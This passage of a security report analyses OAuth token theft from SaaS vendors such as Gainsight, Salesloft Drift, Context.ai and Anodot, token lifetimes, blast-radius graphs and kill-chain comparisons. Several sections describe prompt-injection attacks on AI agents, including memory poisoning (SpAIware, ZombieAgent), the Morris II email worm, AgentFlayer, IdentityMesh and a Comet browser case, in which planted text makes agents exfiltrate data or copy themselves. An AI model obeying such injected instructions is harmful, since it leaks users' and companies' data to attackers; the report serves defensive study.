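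On 20 November, someone claiming to be behind the attack emailed Mandiant, which Gainsight had hired. The email contained a file of 285 Salesforce tokens for the Gainsight connection. The oldest dated from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023.

The investigators never found out where the file came from. They had access to all of Gainsight's systems, backups and logs, and they saw no sign of an intruder or of the tokens leaking from the company. But the logs went back only one year, and neither the current systems nor any backup contained the complete set of tokens. According to Gainsight, the tokens may have leaked from its own systems in the past, or someone may have collected them from systems or devices it did not control. The company decided to act as if they had leaked from its own systems.

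Gainsight also said that each compromised token "was scoped to a single customer", according to SecurityWeek. A file with almost six years of such tokens probably came from somewhere that stored many customers' tokens, possibly Gainsight's own database or a copy of it on someone else's machine.

### Did the Drift theft supply them?

ShinyHunters gave the press a different account, claiming that it broke into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft and so reached another 285 Salesforce tenants. Unit 42 (2025), the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, attributes the claim to reporting by the news site BleepingComputer. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* and Red Hot Cyber's *Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) repeated it.

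Gainsight was a victim of the Drift breach, and it acknowledged in September 2025 that the thieves had probably seen business contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. Support cases can contain working credentials, as Cloudflare's did, so the thieves may have found something they could use against Gainsight.

The file had no tokens from after August 2023, although an intruder who copied Gainsight's token store in the autumn of 2025 should have obtained recent ones. By late November 2025, only about 23% of the tokens in the file still existed in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the others over time. Gainsight concludes that the file is a snapshot from around August 2023 and that this rules out a recent breach.

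That conclusion is slightly too strong, since an intruder in 2025 could have found a forgotten old copy. But the investigators found no such copy, and their year of logs covers the whole period since the Drift theft, so the attackers' claim is possible but has little support.

ShinyHunters claimed 285 tenants, which also matches the number of tokens in the file, so the group may have been counting tokens it held, not tenants it had entered. Austin Larsen, a Google threat analyst, told CyberScoop that ShinyHunters or a related group was probably responsible. Even if the same people carried out both thefts, they could have obtained the old file separately.

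### How quickly did the tokens disappear?

The 23% gives a rough idea of how long a stolen set of tokens stays useful. Suppose the thief copied all 285 tokens in August 2023 and customers then replaced them at a steady rate. If *h* is the half-life in months, the share left after *t* months is:

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

About 27 months passed between August 2023 and late November 2025. Setting the share at 0.23 gives:

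*h* = 27 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.23) ≈ 12.7 months

At that rate, about 5% of the remaining tokens would disappear each month, and half would be gone in the first 13 months. A thief who kept the file for five years would still have about 11 tokens.

Customers probably did not replace their tokens at a steady rate. They may do so in bursts, for example after news of an attack. If most of them replaced their tokens in the autumn of 2025, the stolen set had stayed nearly intact for two years. Some customers may never replace their tokens, and if so, the last few would survive much longer than the formula predicts. With a half-life of 13 months, only about 2% of the tokens issued in October 2017 would have lasted until August 2023, yet at least one did. The date of the copy is also uncertain, and a later date would mean a shorter half-life.

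It is also unclear whether the victim counts are consistent. Twenty-three percent of the 285 tokens is about 66, and each token worked for one customer. But Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances", which are roughly what this report calls tenants. Gainsight had at first put the number of affected customers at three, according to Mogilevsky.

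Google may have counted every tenant where the attackers tried a token, even where the token failed, which would bring its count close to the 250 tokens tested in October. Or many tokens may have disappeared from Gainsight's systems but still worked at Salesforce. A vendor can replace the token it stores without the SaaS product cancelling the old one, and Gainsight's 23% counts only the tokens it still had.

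If 200 of the 285 tokens still worked, each in a different tenant, the same formula gives a half-life of about 53 months. So the tokens' useful half-life could have been about one year or more than four years. The number of tokens that passed the October test would narrow this down, but Gainsight's account doesn't include it.

### How long does a refresh token last?

Gainsight blames the attack on tokens that lived too long, and adds that this was common across the industry. Companies had a practical reason for it, because frequent expiry can break integrations and stop automated jobs. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce each set their own limits:

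| Provider | When an unused refresh token expires | What happens when a user changes their password |
|---|---|---|
| Google | After six months | Tokens with mail scopes stop working, with some exceptions; others continue |
| Microsoft | After 90 days, or 24 hours for single-page browser apps | Tokens held by web-server applications continue |
| Salesforce | Never, under the older default; after 30 days in partner apps that follow the 2026 rules | The partner rules do not cover this |

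The six-month limit comes from a summary of Google's rules by Unified.to, which sells tools for connecting software products. Google also limits refresh tokens to seven days for most outside applications that are still in testing. Each user can have up to 100 refresh tokens per application, and issuing another cancels the oldest without warning.

Microsoft's 90-day limit applies to inactivity, and its listed maximum age is "until-revoked", so an application that renews its access regularly can keep it indefinitely. Since January 2021, organisations have not been able to change these lifetimes directly, though they can require users to sign in more often.

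By default, Salesforce refresh tokens traditionally worked until the user or an administrator revoked them, according to an older version of Salesforce's developer guide. For the application behind Salesforce's command-line tool, neither refresh tokens nor access tokens expire unless an administrator changes the settings, according to Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely*. Salesforce recommends limiting refresh tokens to 90 days and access tokens to 15 minutes.

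Salesforce has since tightened the rules for partner applications that more than two customers use in their live tenants. According to Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps*, these applications' refresh tokens must expire after 30 days without use. The applications must also get a new refresh token each time they renew their access, which is called rotation.

If a thief copies the refresh token that Ruth's sales assistant uses, rotation makes the copy stop working the next time the assistant renews its access. If the thief renews first, the assistant's token fails instead. The *Refresh Tokens* page of *OAuth 2.0 Simplified* explains that a server that receives the same token twice can treat it as copied and revoke all the tokens connected with it.

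The 30-day limit wouldn't be enough by itself, because each use of the token restarts the count, so the assistant's ordinary activity would keep the thief's copy valid. Rotation also falls short if the vendor has abandoned the connection. Nobody else will present the old token, so a thief who meets the server's other checks can keep renewing access.

Microsoft also issues a new refresh token at each renewal but doesn't revoke the old one. In its documentation, Microsoft tells developers to delete the old token securely. A thief who has already copied the old token can still use it to renew access, and the real application's next renewal won't fail as a result.

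Salesforce originally set a deadline of 11 May 2026 for its partner rules. Lightico (2026), a partner, told its customers that Salesforce would enforce the rules by 25 June. Docusign (2026) was still introducing the new settings in early August. When the Klue thefts began on 11 June, some partners had yet to adopt these settings.

### What does a password reset leave in place?

A new password cuts off an application's token only if the provider has chosen to link the two.

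According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing a password revokes the access and refresh tokens of applications that use mail scopes. If Ruth changed her password, the sales assistant would lose access to her mailbox until she approved it again, but a separate grant for her files would remain valid. Programs built on Apps Script, Google's scripting service, keep their access even if they read mail. Revocation is also not triggered when a password expires or when a script sets the same password again with the same hashing.

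At Microsoft, the result depends on the kind of application and on how the password changes. Ruth's assistant runs on a web server and has its own secret, which Microsoft calls a confidential client. As of July 2025, Microsoft's documentation compared such clients with applications on a user's device, which have no secret of their own:

| Event | Web-server application's token | Device application's token, if Ruth signed in with a password |
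|---|---|---|
| Password expires | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| Ruth changes her password | Keeps working | Revoked |
| Ruth resets a forgotten password herself | Keeps working | Revoked |
| Administrator resets it in the Azure portal | Keeps working | Revoked |
| Administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center | Revoked | Revoked |
| Ruth or an administrator revokes her refresh tokens | Revoked | Revoked |

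An administrator who resets Ruth's password in the Azure portal, rather than on one of the other two sites, could therefore leave the stolen token working. Revoking the tokens directly avoids this problem.

Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* warns that password resets and multi-factor authentication are not effective against a malicious application that already has consent. This seems to conflict with the two kinds of reset that do revoke tokens. One likely explanation is that a reset can cancel a token without withdrawing the consent. Applications with their own permissions also don't depend on Ruth's password. A new second factor doesn't stop the application either, because it renews its token without asking Ruth to sign in.

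Grants can also remain active after the employees who made them leave. Google's checklist for departing staff tells administrators to revoke application tokens as well as change the password, because a new password affects only certain products. Some companies suspend the account rather than delete it, so that they can restore it later. Suspension doesn't delete the account's grants, according to *OAuth grants* (2023), an article by the SaaS security vendor Nudge Security.

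Even deleting the account of the person who approved an integration may not disable its tokens. In *OAuth 2.0 Access / Refresh Token*, a discussion on the community forum of HubSpot, a sales and marketing product, a user reports that an integration's tokens still returned data after that person was deleted. A reply explains that the integration belongs to the company's HubSpot account, not to the person who approved it. This makes sense for a connection that a whole department relies on, but someone else then has to take responsibility for it. Microsoft (2026) observes that companies often create applications for temporary use and rarely remove them afterwards. The credential from Klue's abandoned pilot is an example of the risk this creates.

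New restrictions may also leave existing access in place. In September 2025, Salesforce began to block users from applications that their organisation had not installed. *Connected App Restriction Salesforce & LinkPoint ConnectMe*, a notice from the Salesforce partner LinkPoint360, explains that people who had already authorised an application could continue to use it, unless it relied on device codes. A malicious application that a user had authorised before the change might therefore have kept its access.

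### What can an attacker add?

An attacker who expects to lose the first token can set up another way in, most simply a new application with its own grant. The fake Data Loader from the telephone campaign gave the attackers both initial and lasting access, because the employee's approval remained after the call ended. Microsoft classifies this use of connected applications as "Cloud Application Integration", a persistence technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

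An attacker who has connected a separate application can keep access after a breached vendor's tokens are revoked. When Salesforce revoked Gainsight's tokens, it cut off everyone using them, but this would not have affected another application that an intruder had already connected. Mogilevsky warns that attackers often create such "backdoor" integrations, but gives no example from the Gainsight attack.

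An intruder with enough rights can instead add a credential to an application that the tenant already trusts. Many services let an application have more than one secret, so that its developer can replace one without downtime. Adding a second secret doesn't change the application's name or permissions, so an administrator who looks only at the list of applications will see nothing new. Replacing the original secret leaves the intruder's in place. If the application can get tokens for itself, the intruder no longer needs any user's token or password.

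This would help an intruder who wants long-term access, but the thefts from Salesforce customers provide little evidence of it. The changed AWS keys in the Drift case are the closest example, but those were inside the vendor's systems.

Attackers may also keep access through guest accounts, as the one at Salesloft suggests. These accounts can complicate the cleanup because, as Microsoft notes, only a guest's home tenant can revoke the guest's refresh tokens. If the attacker controls that tenant, the organisation hosting the guest has to block or remove the account instead.

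Additions like these require more permissions than reading data does, and they can leave a new entry in a log or settings page. The Drift, Gainsight and Klue intruders exported customers' data over about one to ten days, and the stolen tokens lasted long enough for that. A thief who wants one large copy of the data for extortion has less reason to take the extra risk.

### Instructions that outlast the session

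A language model doesn't carry instructions from one session to the next. An attacker who steers an agent therefore has to inject them each time, unless something else adds them to the model's context again. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways to avoid repeating the injection.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, as in EchoLeak, the instructions stay in an email or other item that the agent may find again. If Ruth asks about the same pump order next week, the assistant may retrieve the malicious email and follow its instructions again, but it probably won't if she asks about something unrelated.

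In retrieval-independent persistence, the attacker gets instructions into the agent's long-term memory. Some assistants save facts and preferences about their users, such as a preferred format for reports, and add them to later conversations. If an injected instruction is saved this way, the model reads it in every session, whatever the user asks.

Suppose Ruth starts 200 sessions a month and four of them concern the pump order. The planted email has at most four chances to influence the assistant, while a poisoned memory has 200. Brodt and colleagues describe reactivation from memory as guaranteed, but this means only that the model will read the instructions again. It may still refuse to follow them, or a safeguard may block the result.

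SpAIware, from September 2024, showed that an attacker could keep access to ChatGPT through its long-term memory. When ChatGPT visited a web page with hidden instructions, it saved them to memory. The instructions then entered later conversations and could make ChatGPT keep sending data to the attacker without another visit to the page. In August 2025, a related attack did the same to Windsurf, a coding assistant, with instructions planted in source code.

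ZombieAgent, from January 2026, is closer to Ruth's situation because it reached ChatGPT through an email or file that the user received. It used memory to persist between sessions and could steal data. Brodt and colleagues record that it could also spread by copying itself.

Of the 36 incidents and studies in the paper's review, nine involve persistence that depends on retrieval, and another six involve persistence that does not. Three of those six targeted ChatGPT and three targeted coding assistants. The paper classes only one of the six, ZombieAgent, as an attack on an enterprise tool, so there is much less evidence about memory poisoning in business agents than about long-lived stolen tokens.

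Revoking a token doesn't remove either kind of instruction. If Ruth's employer disconnects the sales assistant after an attack and later reconnects it with the same memory, the assistant may follow the old instructions with a new token. Someone has to find and delete the memory entry. They also have to remove the original email, or the assistant could read it and save the instructions again.

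## How does one stolen token lead to other systems and organisations?

A stolen token directly opens only what is within its effective access. To get further, attackers use credentials they find in the data it exposes, accounts that open other accounts, and vendors that hold tokens for many customers. A single attack can combine all three, as a 2026 attack on the hosting company Vercel may have done.

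### Three ways to expand

Business data often contains working credentials, such as the tokens in Cloudflare's support cases. An attacker who can read the data can try those credentials on other systems.

Some accounts give access to others by design. Many companies let employees sign in to other products with their Google or Microsoft account, and many products send password-reset links by email. An attacker who took over an employee's work account might get into the company's expenses system without knowing the employee's password for it.

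A token holder opens many organisations at once, as the thefts from Salesloft and Klue showed.

Attackers were still using these routes in the autumn of 2026. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes a leaked key for LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models. Nobody had revoked the key, so attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens and then published a software package that steals more credentials from whoever installs it. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, announced a breach that may have exposed 1.4% of its users' keys for AI providers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Thieves can use such keys to run AI models at the victim's expense, and Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026) reports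 that attackers have been collecting AI access tokens for this purpose.

### Context.ai and Vercel

In 2026 an attacker started from the servers of Context.ai, an AI company, and reached credentials belonging to customers of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. Context.ai had released AI Office Suite in June 2025. Its agents helped individual users make documents, presentations and spreadsheets, and users could also let the agents act in their other applications.

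In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. According to its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the company stopped the intrusion, hired CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer, and shut down the environment and the product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of the product's users.

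The intruder apparently used one of those tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" for permissions. Context.ai also says that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed such broad access. Closing the AWS environment did not help Vercel, because the intruder had already copied the tokens.

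According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal Vercel environment. The attacker went on to list and decrypt customers' environment variables, where developers often keep database passwords and keys for other services.

Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which stopped anyone from reading it back. Vercel reports the theft only of variables without this mark. The mark was off by default, according to *The Vercel Breach* (2026) by the security company Trend Micro. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that the company encrypted all variables in storage. As at Klue, encryption did little to stop an intruder inside a system that could decrypt the data.

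Neither company has explained how the attacker turned a token into control of the whole Google account. A token with broad scopes lets its holder read mail and files, but it doesn't normally reveal the account's password. The next step is also unclear, though Trend Micro suggests the attacker may have used a shared sign-in, credentials from the employee's mail or files, or another connected tool.

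How the intruder first got into Context.ai is even less certain. Hudson Rock, which sells information about computers infected with password-stealing malware, found that one such program, Lumma Stealer, had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The stolen logins included those for Google Workspace and several developer services.

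Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) calls it "highly probable" that the intruder used this infection to get in, because it was the only one at Context.ai in the firm's database. The timing fits, but the database wouldn't show an intruder who got in some other way. Hudson Rock also notes that the employee had opened Vercel pages for managing environment variables. The page addresses show that these were for Context.ai's own projects, so the visits don't explain how anyone reached other customers' variables.

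Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and lists Context.ai's statement among its sources, but that statement doesn't mention malware. The cloud security company Wiz more accurately calls the link between the infection and the breach unconfirmed in *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026).

The evidence for each step varies:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source and status |
|---|---|---|
| February | Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer | Reported by Hudson Rock; its role in the breach is unproved |
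| March | An intruder enters Context.ai's AWS environment | Confirmed by Context.ai |
| March | The intruder copies users' OAuth tokens | Context.ai says this is likely |
| March or April | The attacker takes over a Vercel employee's Google account | Confirmed by Vercel; Context.ai says the attacker appears to have used a stolen token |
| By 19 April | The attacker reads customers' environment variables | Confirmed by Vercel |
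| 10 April | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer about a leaked key | Reported by that customer alone |
| 18 April | Someone offers Vercel's data for sale | The offer is documented; most of its contents are unverified |

The customer who received OpenAI's warning said the key had existed only in Vercel. If so, it had leaked at least nine days before Vercel announced the breach on 19 April. This doesn't show that Vercel knew about the breach that early.

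The seller used the ShinyHunters name on BreachForums, a criminal marketplace, and claimed to have about 580 employee records, source code, internal messages, and tokens for GitHub and npm, a public library of software packages. Someone also reportedly demanded $2 million over Telegram. According to Help Net Security, the seller said the data could enable "the largest supply chain attack ever", meaning one that spreads through software other companies use. Known members of ShinyHunters denied involvement. The offer came a day before Vercel's announcement, according to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'*. The seller therefore probably knew about the break-in, but the timing doesn't show that they had everything they listed.

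Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket found no tampering with the packages Vercel publishes, which would have been the most dangerous outcome. Rauch said he strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attack, because the attacker moved so quickly and knew Vercel's systems so well. Vercel has published no evidence that would distinguish the use of AI from ordinary automation or careful preparation.

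Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers. A wider search found a few more accounts affected by the same incident, and a few others that seemed to have been compromised separately, outside Vercel's systems. Vercel has not published a total. It warned customers that deleting their projects would not be enough, because the stolen keys could still give access to their other systems. On 16 October 2026, almost six months after the announcement, Vercel declared the remediation complete and closed the incident.

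### Anodot

Anodot sells AI software that watches companies' business data for unusual changes. It needs access to the places where customers store this data, such as Snowflake. On 4 April 2026, Anodot reported outages in its connections to Snowflake and two Amazon services. Three days later, according to Cardiet (2026) in *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS*, reports emerged that thieves were using tokens stolen from Anodot to access more than a dozen customers' environments.

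Snowflake confirmed unusual activity in a small number of customers' accounts, linked it to an unnamed outside integration, and locked the potentially affected accounts. It said that its own systems had no vulnerability and had not been compromised. ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen data from dozens of companies and to have had access to Anodot for some time. Payoneer, a payments company, acknowledged the Anodot incident but said it was not affected. RH-ISAC, a group that shares security information among retailers and hospitality companies, reports these statements in *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026).

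The video platform Vimeo confirmed the loss of technical data, video titles and some email addresses, according to ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* (2026) reports that the attackers later released more than 106 gigabytes of data, apparently after ransom negotiations failed. ShinyHunters also named the video game company Rockstar Games as a victim, and Cardiet reports that part of the company's data leaked.

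The attackers also tried to take data from Salesforce, but were detected before they succeeded. RH-ISAC describes this as a move from Snowflake to Salesforce, but also says that the attackers used the stolen authentication tokens. If those tokens came from Anodot, the attackers were using the same store of tokens a second time, as with the Drift Email tokens. In that case, a customer could have removed every password from its Snowflake data and still have been exposed.

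### Drawing the routes as a graph

A company can draw these routes as a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows called edges. Each node is an account or a data store. An arrow from one node to another means the first holds a token or other credential for the second. If Ruth can use her work account to sign in to her expenses system, the work account counts as holding a credential for that system.

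The blast radius of a node is the node itself and every other node reachable from it by following one or more arrows.

Suppose the vendor of Ruth's sales assistant serves 40 companies and holds a token for each company's customer database. The vendor also holds tokens for Ruth's mailbox and file store. A supplier's technician once mistakenly emailed Ruth an administrator's password for the supplier's ordering system. An administrator of that system can read the passwords for 25 other companies' purchasing systems.

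| Distance from the vendor's token store | What the attacker reaches | New nodes |
|---|---|---|
| One arrow | 40 customer databases, Ruth's mailbox and Ruth's file store | 42 |
| Two arrows | The supplier's ordering system | 1 |
| Three arrows | 25 purchasing systems | 25 |

An intruder in the vendor's token store can therefore reach 68 other nodes. The 25 companies at the end may never have heard of the vendor. An attacker who starts with only Ruth's mailbox can reach the 26 nodes beyond the email with the password.

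Removing one arrow can make a large difference or almost none. It also matters whether the password exists anywhere else, for example in a spreadsheet in Ruth's file store:

| Change | Blast radius if the password is only in the mailbox | Blast radius if it is also in the file store |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 68 |
| Disconnect the file store from the assistant | 67 | 67 |
| Disconnect the mailbox from the assistant | 41 | 67 |
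| Delete the email with the password | 42 | 68 |
| Change the password at the supplier | 42 | 42 |

Deleting the email cuts off 26 nodes if it contains the only copy of the password, but has no effect if another copy exists. Changing the password removes every arrow that depends on it, wherever the copies are, even after a thief has taken the email. However, the supplier has to make that change and may not know about the email.

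The figure of 68 is a maximum, because some of the credentials may no longer work. Let *q* be the chance that the administrator's password still works, and suppose that all the other credentials do. The expected number of nodes the attacker reaches is:

42 + 26*q*

With a 50% chance, this comes to 55. Counting nodes also gives a folder of brochures the same weight as a payroll system, so a company might want to weight each node by the harm its loss would cause.

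In the Vercel case, the path of access ran from Context.ai's token store to the employee's Google account, then to the employee's Vercel account, the internal environment and the customers' variables. Each variable that contained a working key also gave access to a customer's own system. The stolen token could not have started this chain without the "Allow All" grant. A customer who marked a variable as sensitive blocked only the path to that variable.

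Vercel now sells a service that removes some arrows of this kind. *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) describes agents that request a short-lived token for each task, so the application stores no permanent token. A GitHub token can be limited to reading one repository. An intruder who gets into the application's stored settings would then find less to steal. But the service that issues the tokens can access all the connected products, so it becomes a node in the graph with many arrows of its own.

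### Spread between agents

Agents can connect systems in ways that don't appear in any list of tokens. If one agent reads text that another wrote, instructions injected into the first agent's input can be passed on in that text. The attacks described below are all research demonstrations, not criminal campaigns.

Morris II, from March 2024, is a worm that targets AI email assistants. Worms are usually programs that spread by copying themselves, but Morris II is only text in an email. When an assistant finds the email while drafting a message, the text makes the assistant copy that text into the draft, along with private information from the user's mail. The recipient's assistant may later do the same.

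Researchers tested the Morris II worm in a controlled setting with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose email became public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The worm can spread without the recipient opening anything, but only if the assistant automatically stores, retrieves and processes the email. No one has observed such a worm spreading through public email.

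A simple formula shows what it would need to spread. Suppose each compromised assistant writes *m* messages to new people, a fraction *f* of them use a vulnerable assistant, and each message to such an assistant succeeds with probability *s*. The average number of new infections from each assistant is:

*R* = *m* × *f* × *s*

The worm grows at first if *R* is above 1. With *s* at 0.2, five messages per assistant are just enough to sustain it if everyone uses a vulnerable assistant. If only one person in ten uses one, it takes 50 messages. If *s* were 0.024, the lowest attack success rate in PromptArmor's tests of office agents, it would take about 417 messages, still with one person in ten using a vulnerable assistant. Those tests didn't measure self-copying, so this is only a rough guide to how much a more resistant model could slow a worm.

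Brodt and colleagues record lateral movement in 11 of their 36 cases, but they use the term broadly. They list self-replication for only two of the 11, Morris II and ZombieAgent. In some of the others, one agent triggers another on the same device, or one application stores text that a different application reads later.

AgentFlayer is a set of attacks that Zenity, an AI security company, demonstrated on six agent products in August 2025. One of them starts with a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking tasks and faults. Some companies create these tickets automatically from messages that outsiders send. Cursor, a coding assistant connected to Jira, reads the ticket while helping a developer, follows hidden instructions in it and extracts credentials. *AgentFlayer* (2025) advertises "real-world attacks", but the attacks it describes are simulations.

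In another attack, planted customer records made Salesforce's Einstein assistant redirect customers' messages to addresses the attacker controlled, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

*IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025) describes an attack that needs only one agent, a support employee's assistant with access to a ticket system, Notion for notes, Slack for chat, and GitHub. An outsider writes instructions in the company's contact form, which creates a ticket. When the employee asks the assistant to handle new tickets, it follows those instructions by collecting internal information from Notion and Slack and posting it on GitHub. Each product receives a request that the employee's account is allowed to make.

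An agent that can read and write in *n* systems can carry data from any of them to any other, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) routes. Four systems have 12 routes and five have 20, so each new connection adds more routes than the last. Lanyado and colleagues recommend giving each agent a single narrow identity, but they concede that this doesn't always help and also suggest requiring the user's approval whenever data moves between systems.

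In a demonstration of a similar attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, a planted GitHub post led the agent to copy a private email into a public comment. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's content, but the agent could open both sites with the user's logins. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), a University of Washington study of seven such browsers, found that their designs vary widely. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious website that managed to inject instructions could use the agent to steal content from other sites.

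Newer research has made worms less dependent on a particular product. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that spreads between agent frameworks through files the agents keep, without anyone clicking anything. In tests, it crossed between frameworks in chains of three steps.

### Is the blast radius ten times larger?

Obsidian Security claims in *UNC6395* (2025) that the Drift attack affected ten times as many organisations as earlier breaches of Salesforce customers, in which attackers targeted one company at a time. The article puts the number of Drift victims at more than 700, which would imply about 70 earlier victims, but it doesn't give that number, name the breaches it counted or explain how it counted them. The 700 is also uncertain, since Google used the same figure for companies that might have been affected.

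Obsidian also describes the tenfold difference in other ways. The article calls the Drift breach "10x more damaging" and states as a general rule that attacks through integrations affect ten times as many companies as attacks with stolen credentials. A product page, Obsidian Security's *Secure your SaaS integrations end-to-end*, describes a tenfold increase in "breach impact". But the number of victims does not measure damage, and Obsidian has an interest in making the larger claim because it sells protection for integrations.

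In a 2026 account, Obsidian Security contrasts attackers who took data "one organization at a time" with a single breach that gave access to more than 700. The ratio per break-in would be about 700 to 1, so the tenfold figure must compare whole campaigns. The size of the earlier campaigns depended largely on how many employees the attackers deceived.

Other breaches of token holders produced very different numbers:

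| Token holder | Larger estimate or claim | Smaller, better-supported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft (Drift) | More than 700 companies, estimated by Google | 22 companies had confirmed an impact by early September 2025 |
| Gainsight | More than 200 tenants potentially affected, according to Google | 3 customers, in Gainsight's first count |
| Klue | 195 companies, claimed by an extortion group | More than a dozen companies confirmed an impact |
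| Anodot | Dozens of companies, claimed by ShinyHunters | More than a dozen customer environments, according to news reports |
| Context.ai | Hundreds of users potentially affected, according to Vercel | 1 company, Vercel, confirmed by name |

The tenfold claim may be roughly right for Drift, but it doesn't hold for all breaches of this kind. If earlier campaigns had about 70 victims, even the extortion group's figure for Klue is less than three times that, and the reported figure for Anodot is well below 70.

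A vendor's customer count is also a poor guide. Salesloft had more than 5,000 customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so Google's estimate would be at most 14% of them. But many of those customers may not have used Drift, so the share of exposed companies that lost data could be much higher. Context.ai did not reveal how many of its customers were affected, according to The Hacker News (2026), so even the starting number is unclear in that case.

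Early estimates can also be too high. Trend Micro first reported that the Vercel breach lasted 22 months and exposed customers across the whole platform, then corrected this to about two months and a limited set of teams. It also estimates that a company with 50 Vercel projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials there, assuming 10 to 30 variables per project. This counts every variable as a credential, although some contain only ordinary settings.

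The figures in the table mostly cover organisations directly connected to the token holder. For example, no count of Context.ai's victims includes Vercel's customers, whose keys the attacker read.

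## How do these phases compare with the classic intrusion models?

The 2011 kill chain describes an intruder who sends a malicious file to a company's computer and then operates that computer from outside. Each of its seven phases has some counterpart in attacks on SaaS-connected agents, but a few are minimal and others take place at a different company.

| 2011 phase | Token theft | Agent steering |
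|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find vendors that hold many tokens; later, list and count the records in each tenant | Learn which assistant the target uses; sometimes the planted text also makes the agent look around |
| Weaponization | Nothing for a copied token; a false application if an employee has to approve one | Write the instructions |
| Delivery | Nothing reaches the customer, except a call or message when the attacker needs an approval | Send an email, fill in a web form or share a document |
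| Exploitation | Gain use of the token | The agent follows the instructions |
| Installation | Rely on the existing grant, or add a new one | Leave the text where the agent will find it again, or get it into the agent's memory |
| Command and control | Make ordinary calls to the product's interface | Usually nothing; in a few demonstrations the agent fetches new instructions |
| Actions on objectives | Export records and search them for credentials | The agent sends data out or changes records |

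### What changes in each phase

An attacker who already has a working token can skip weaponization, because there is no malicious file to build. The telephone campaign against Salesforce customers still included this phase. MITRE's *Salesforce Data Exfiltration (C0059)* lists 18 techniques from that campaign, six of which concern preparation. The attackers used hijacked email accounts to open Salesforce trial accounts, then created their fake applications there. The victims could not have seen this, but Salesforce might have, since it hosted the accounts.

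The delivery phase also disappears for customers of a breached vendor. It is almost unchanged in agent steering, since the attacker often still sends an email. But the email contains sentences that steer the agent, whereas an attacker in 2011 would have attached an exploit, so a scanner that looks for malicious code finds none.

Installation relies on permissions or stored text. Push Security's *System integrations* describes an integration that belongs to a whole tenant as "somewhat equivalent to migrating to a system process". Malware that runs inside one user's program stops when the program closes, so it moves into a process that the operating system keeps running. Similarly, an integration owned by the tenant outlives the account of whoever set it up. The comparison fails at cleanup, because nobody can wipe and reinstall a company's Salesforce tenant the way a technician can wipe an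 infected laptop.

In the command and control phase of the 2011 model, the infected machine calls out to the attacker's server, and the company may notice the unfamiliar destination in its own network traffic. A token thief instead calls the SaaS product directly. That traffic never crosses the company's network, so the company can detect it only in the product's logs.

Reconnaissance comes first in the 2011 kill chain, but a token thief does it repeatedly. The Drift intruder searched Salesloft's systems, then each customer's tenant, and finally, as Google found, the exported data. Defenders could have observed the first two searches.

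Hutchins and colleagues expected defenders to learn from one group's repeated attempts against the same company. Here, a group mostly repeats its attempts across different companies. The network addresses in Cloudflare's logs matched those Google had published from the wider campaign, so a company could use another victim's evidence to find its own intrusion. Defenders can still use the old method, but it depends on victims publishing what they find.

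### MITRE ATT&CK: a catalogue without an order

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started ATT&CK in 2013 to document attacks on Windows networks, and it now also covers cloud services and SaaS. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique as the way the attacker does it. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may not include all of them. MITRE regards ATT&CK and the kill chain as complementary, with ATT&CK describing behaviour in more detail.

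Schnackenburg is wrong that ATT&CK "follows the same flow" as the kill chain. The mistake is easy to make because MITRE arranges the tactics in columns that run from preparation on the left to damage on the right.

The current version is ATT&CK 20, released on 13 October 2026 and since updated to 20.1. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its section for company systems has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Four entries cover most of what happened in the token thefts:

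| Entry | Tactic | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| T1528, Steal Application Access Token | Credential Access | Copies a token or tricks a user into granting one |
| T1550.001, Application Access Token | Lateral Movement | Presents a stolen token in place of a login |
| T1671, Cloud Application Integration | Persistence | Adds an application, or takes over one that the tenant already trusts |
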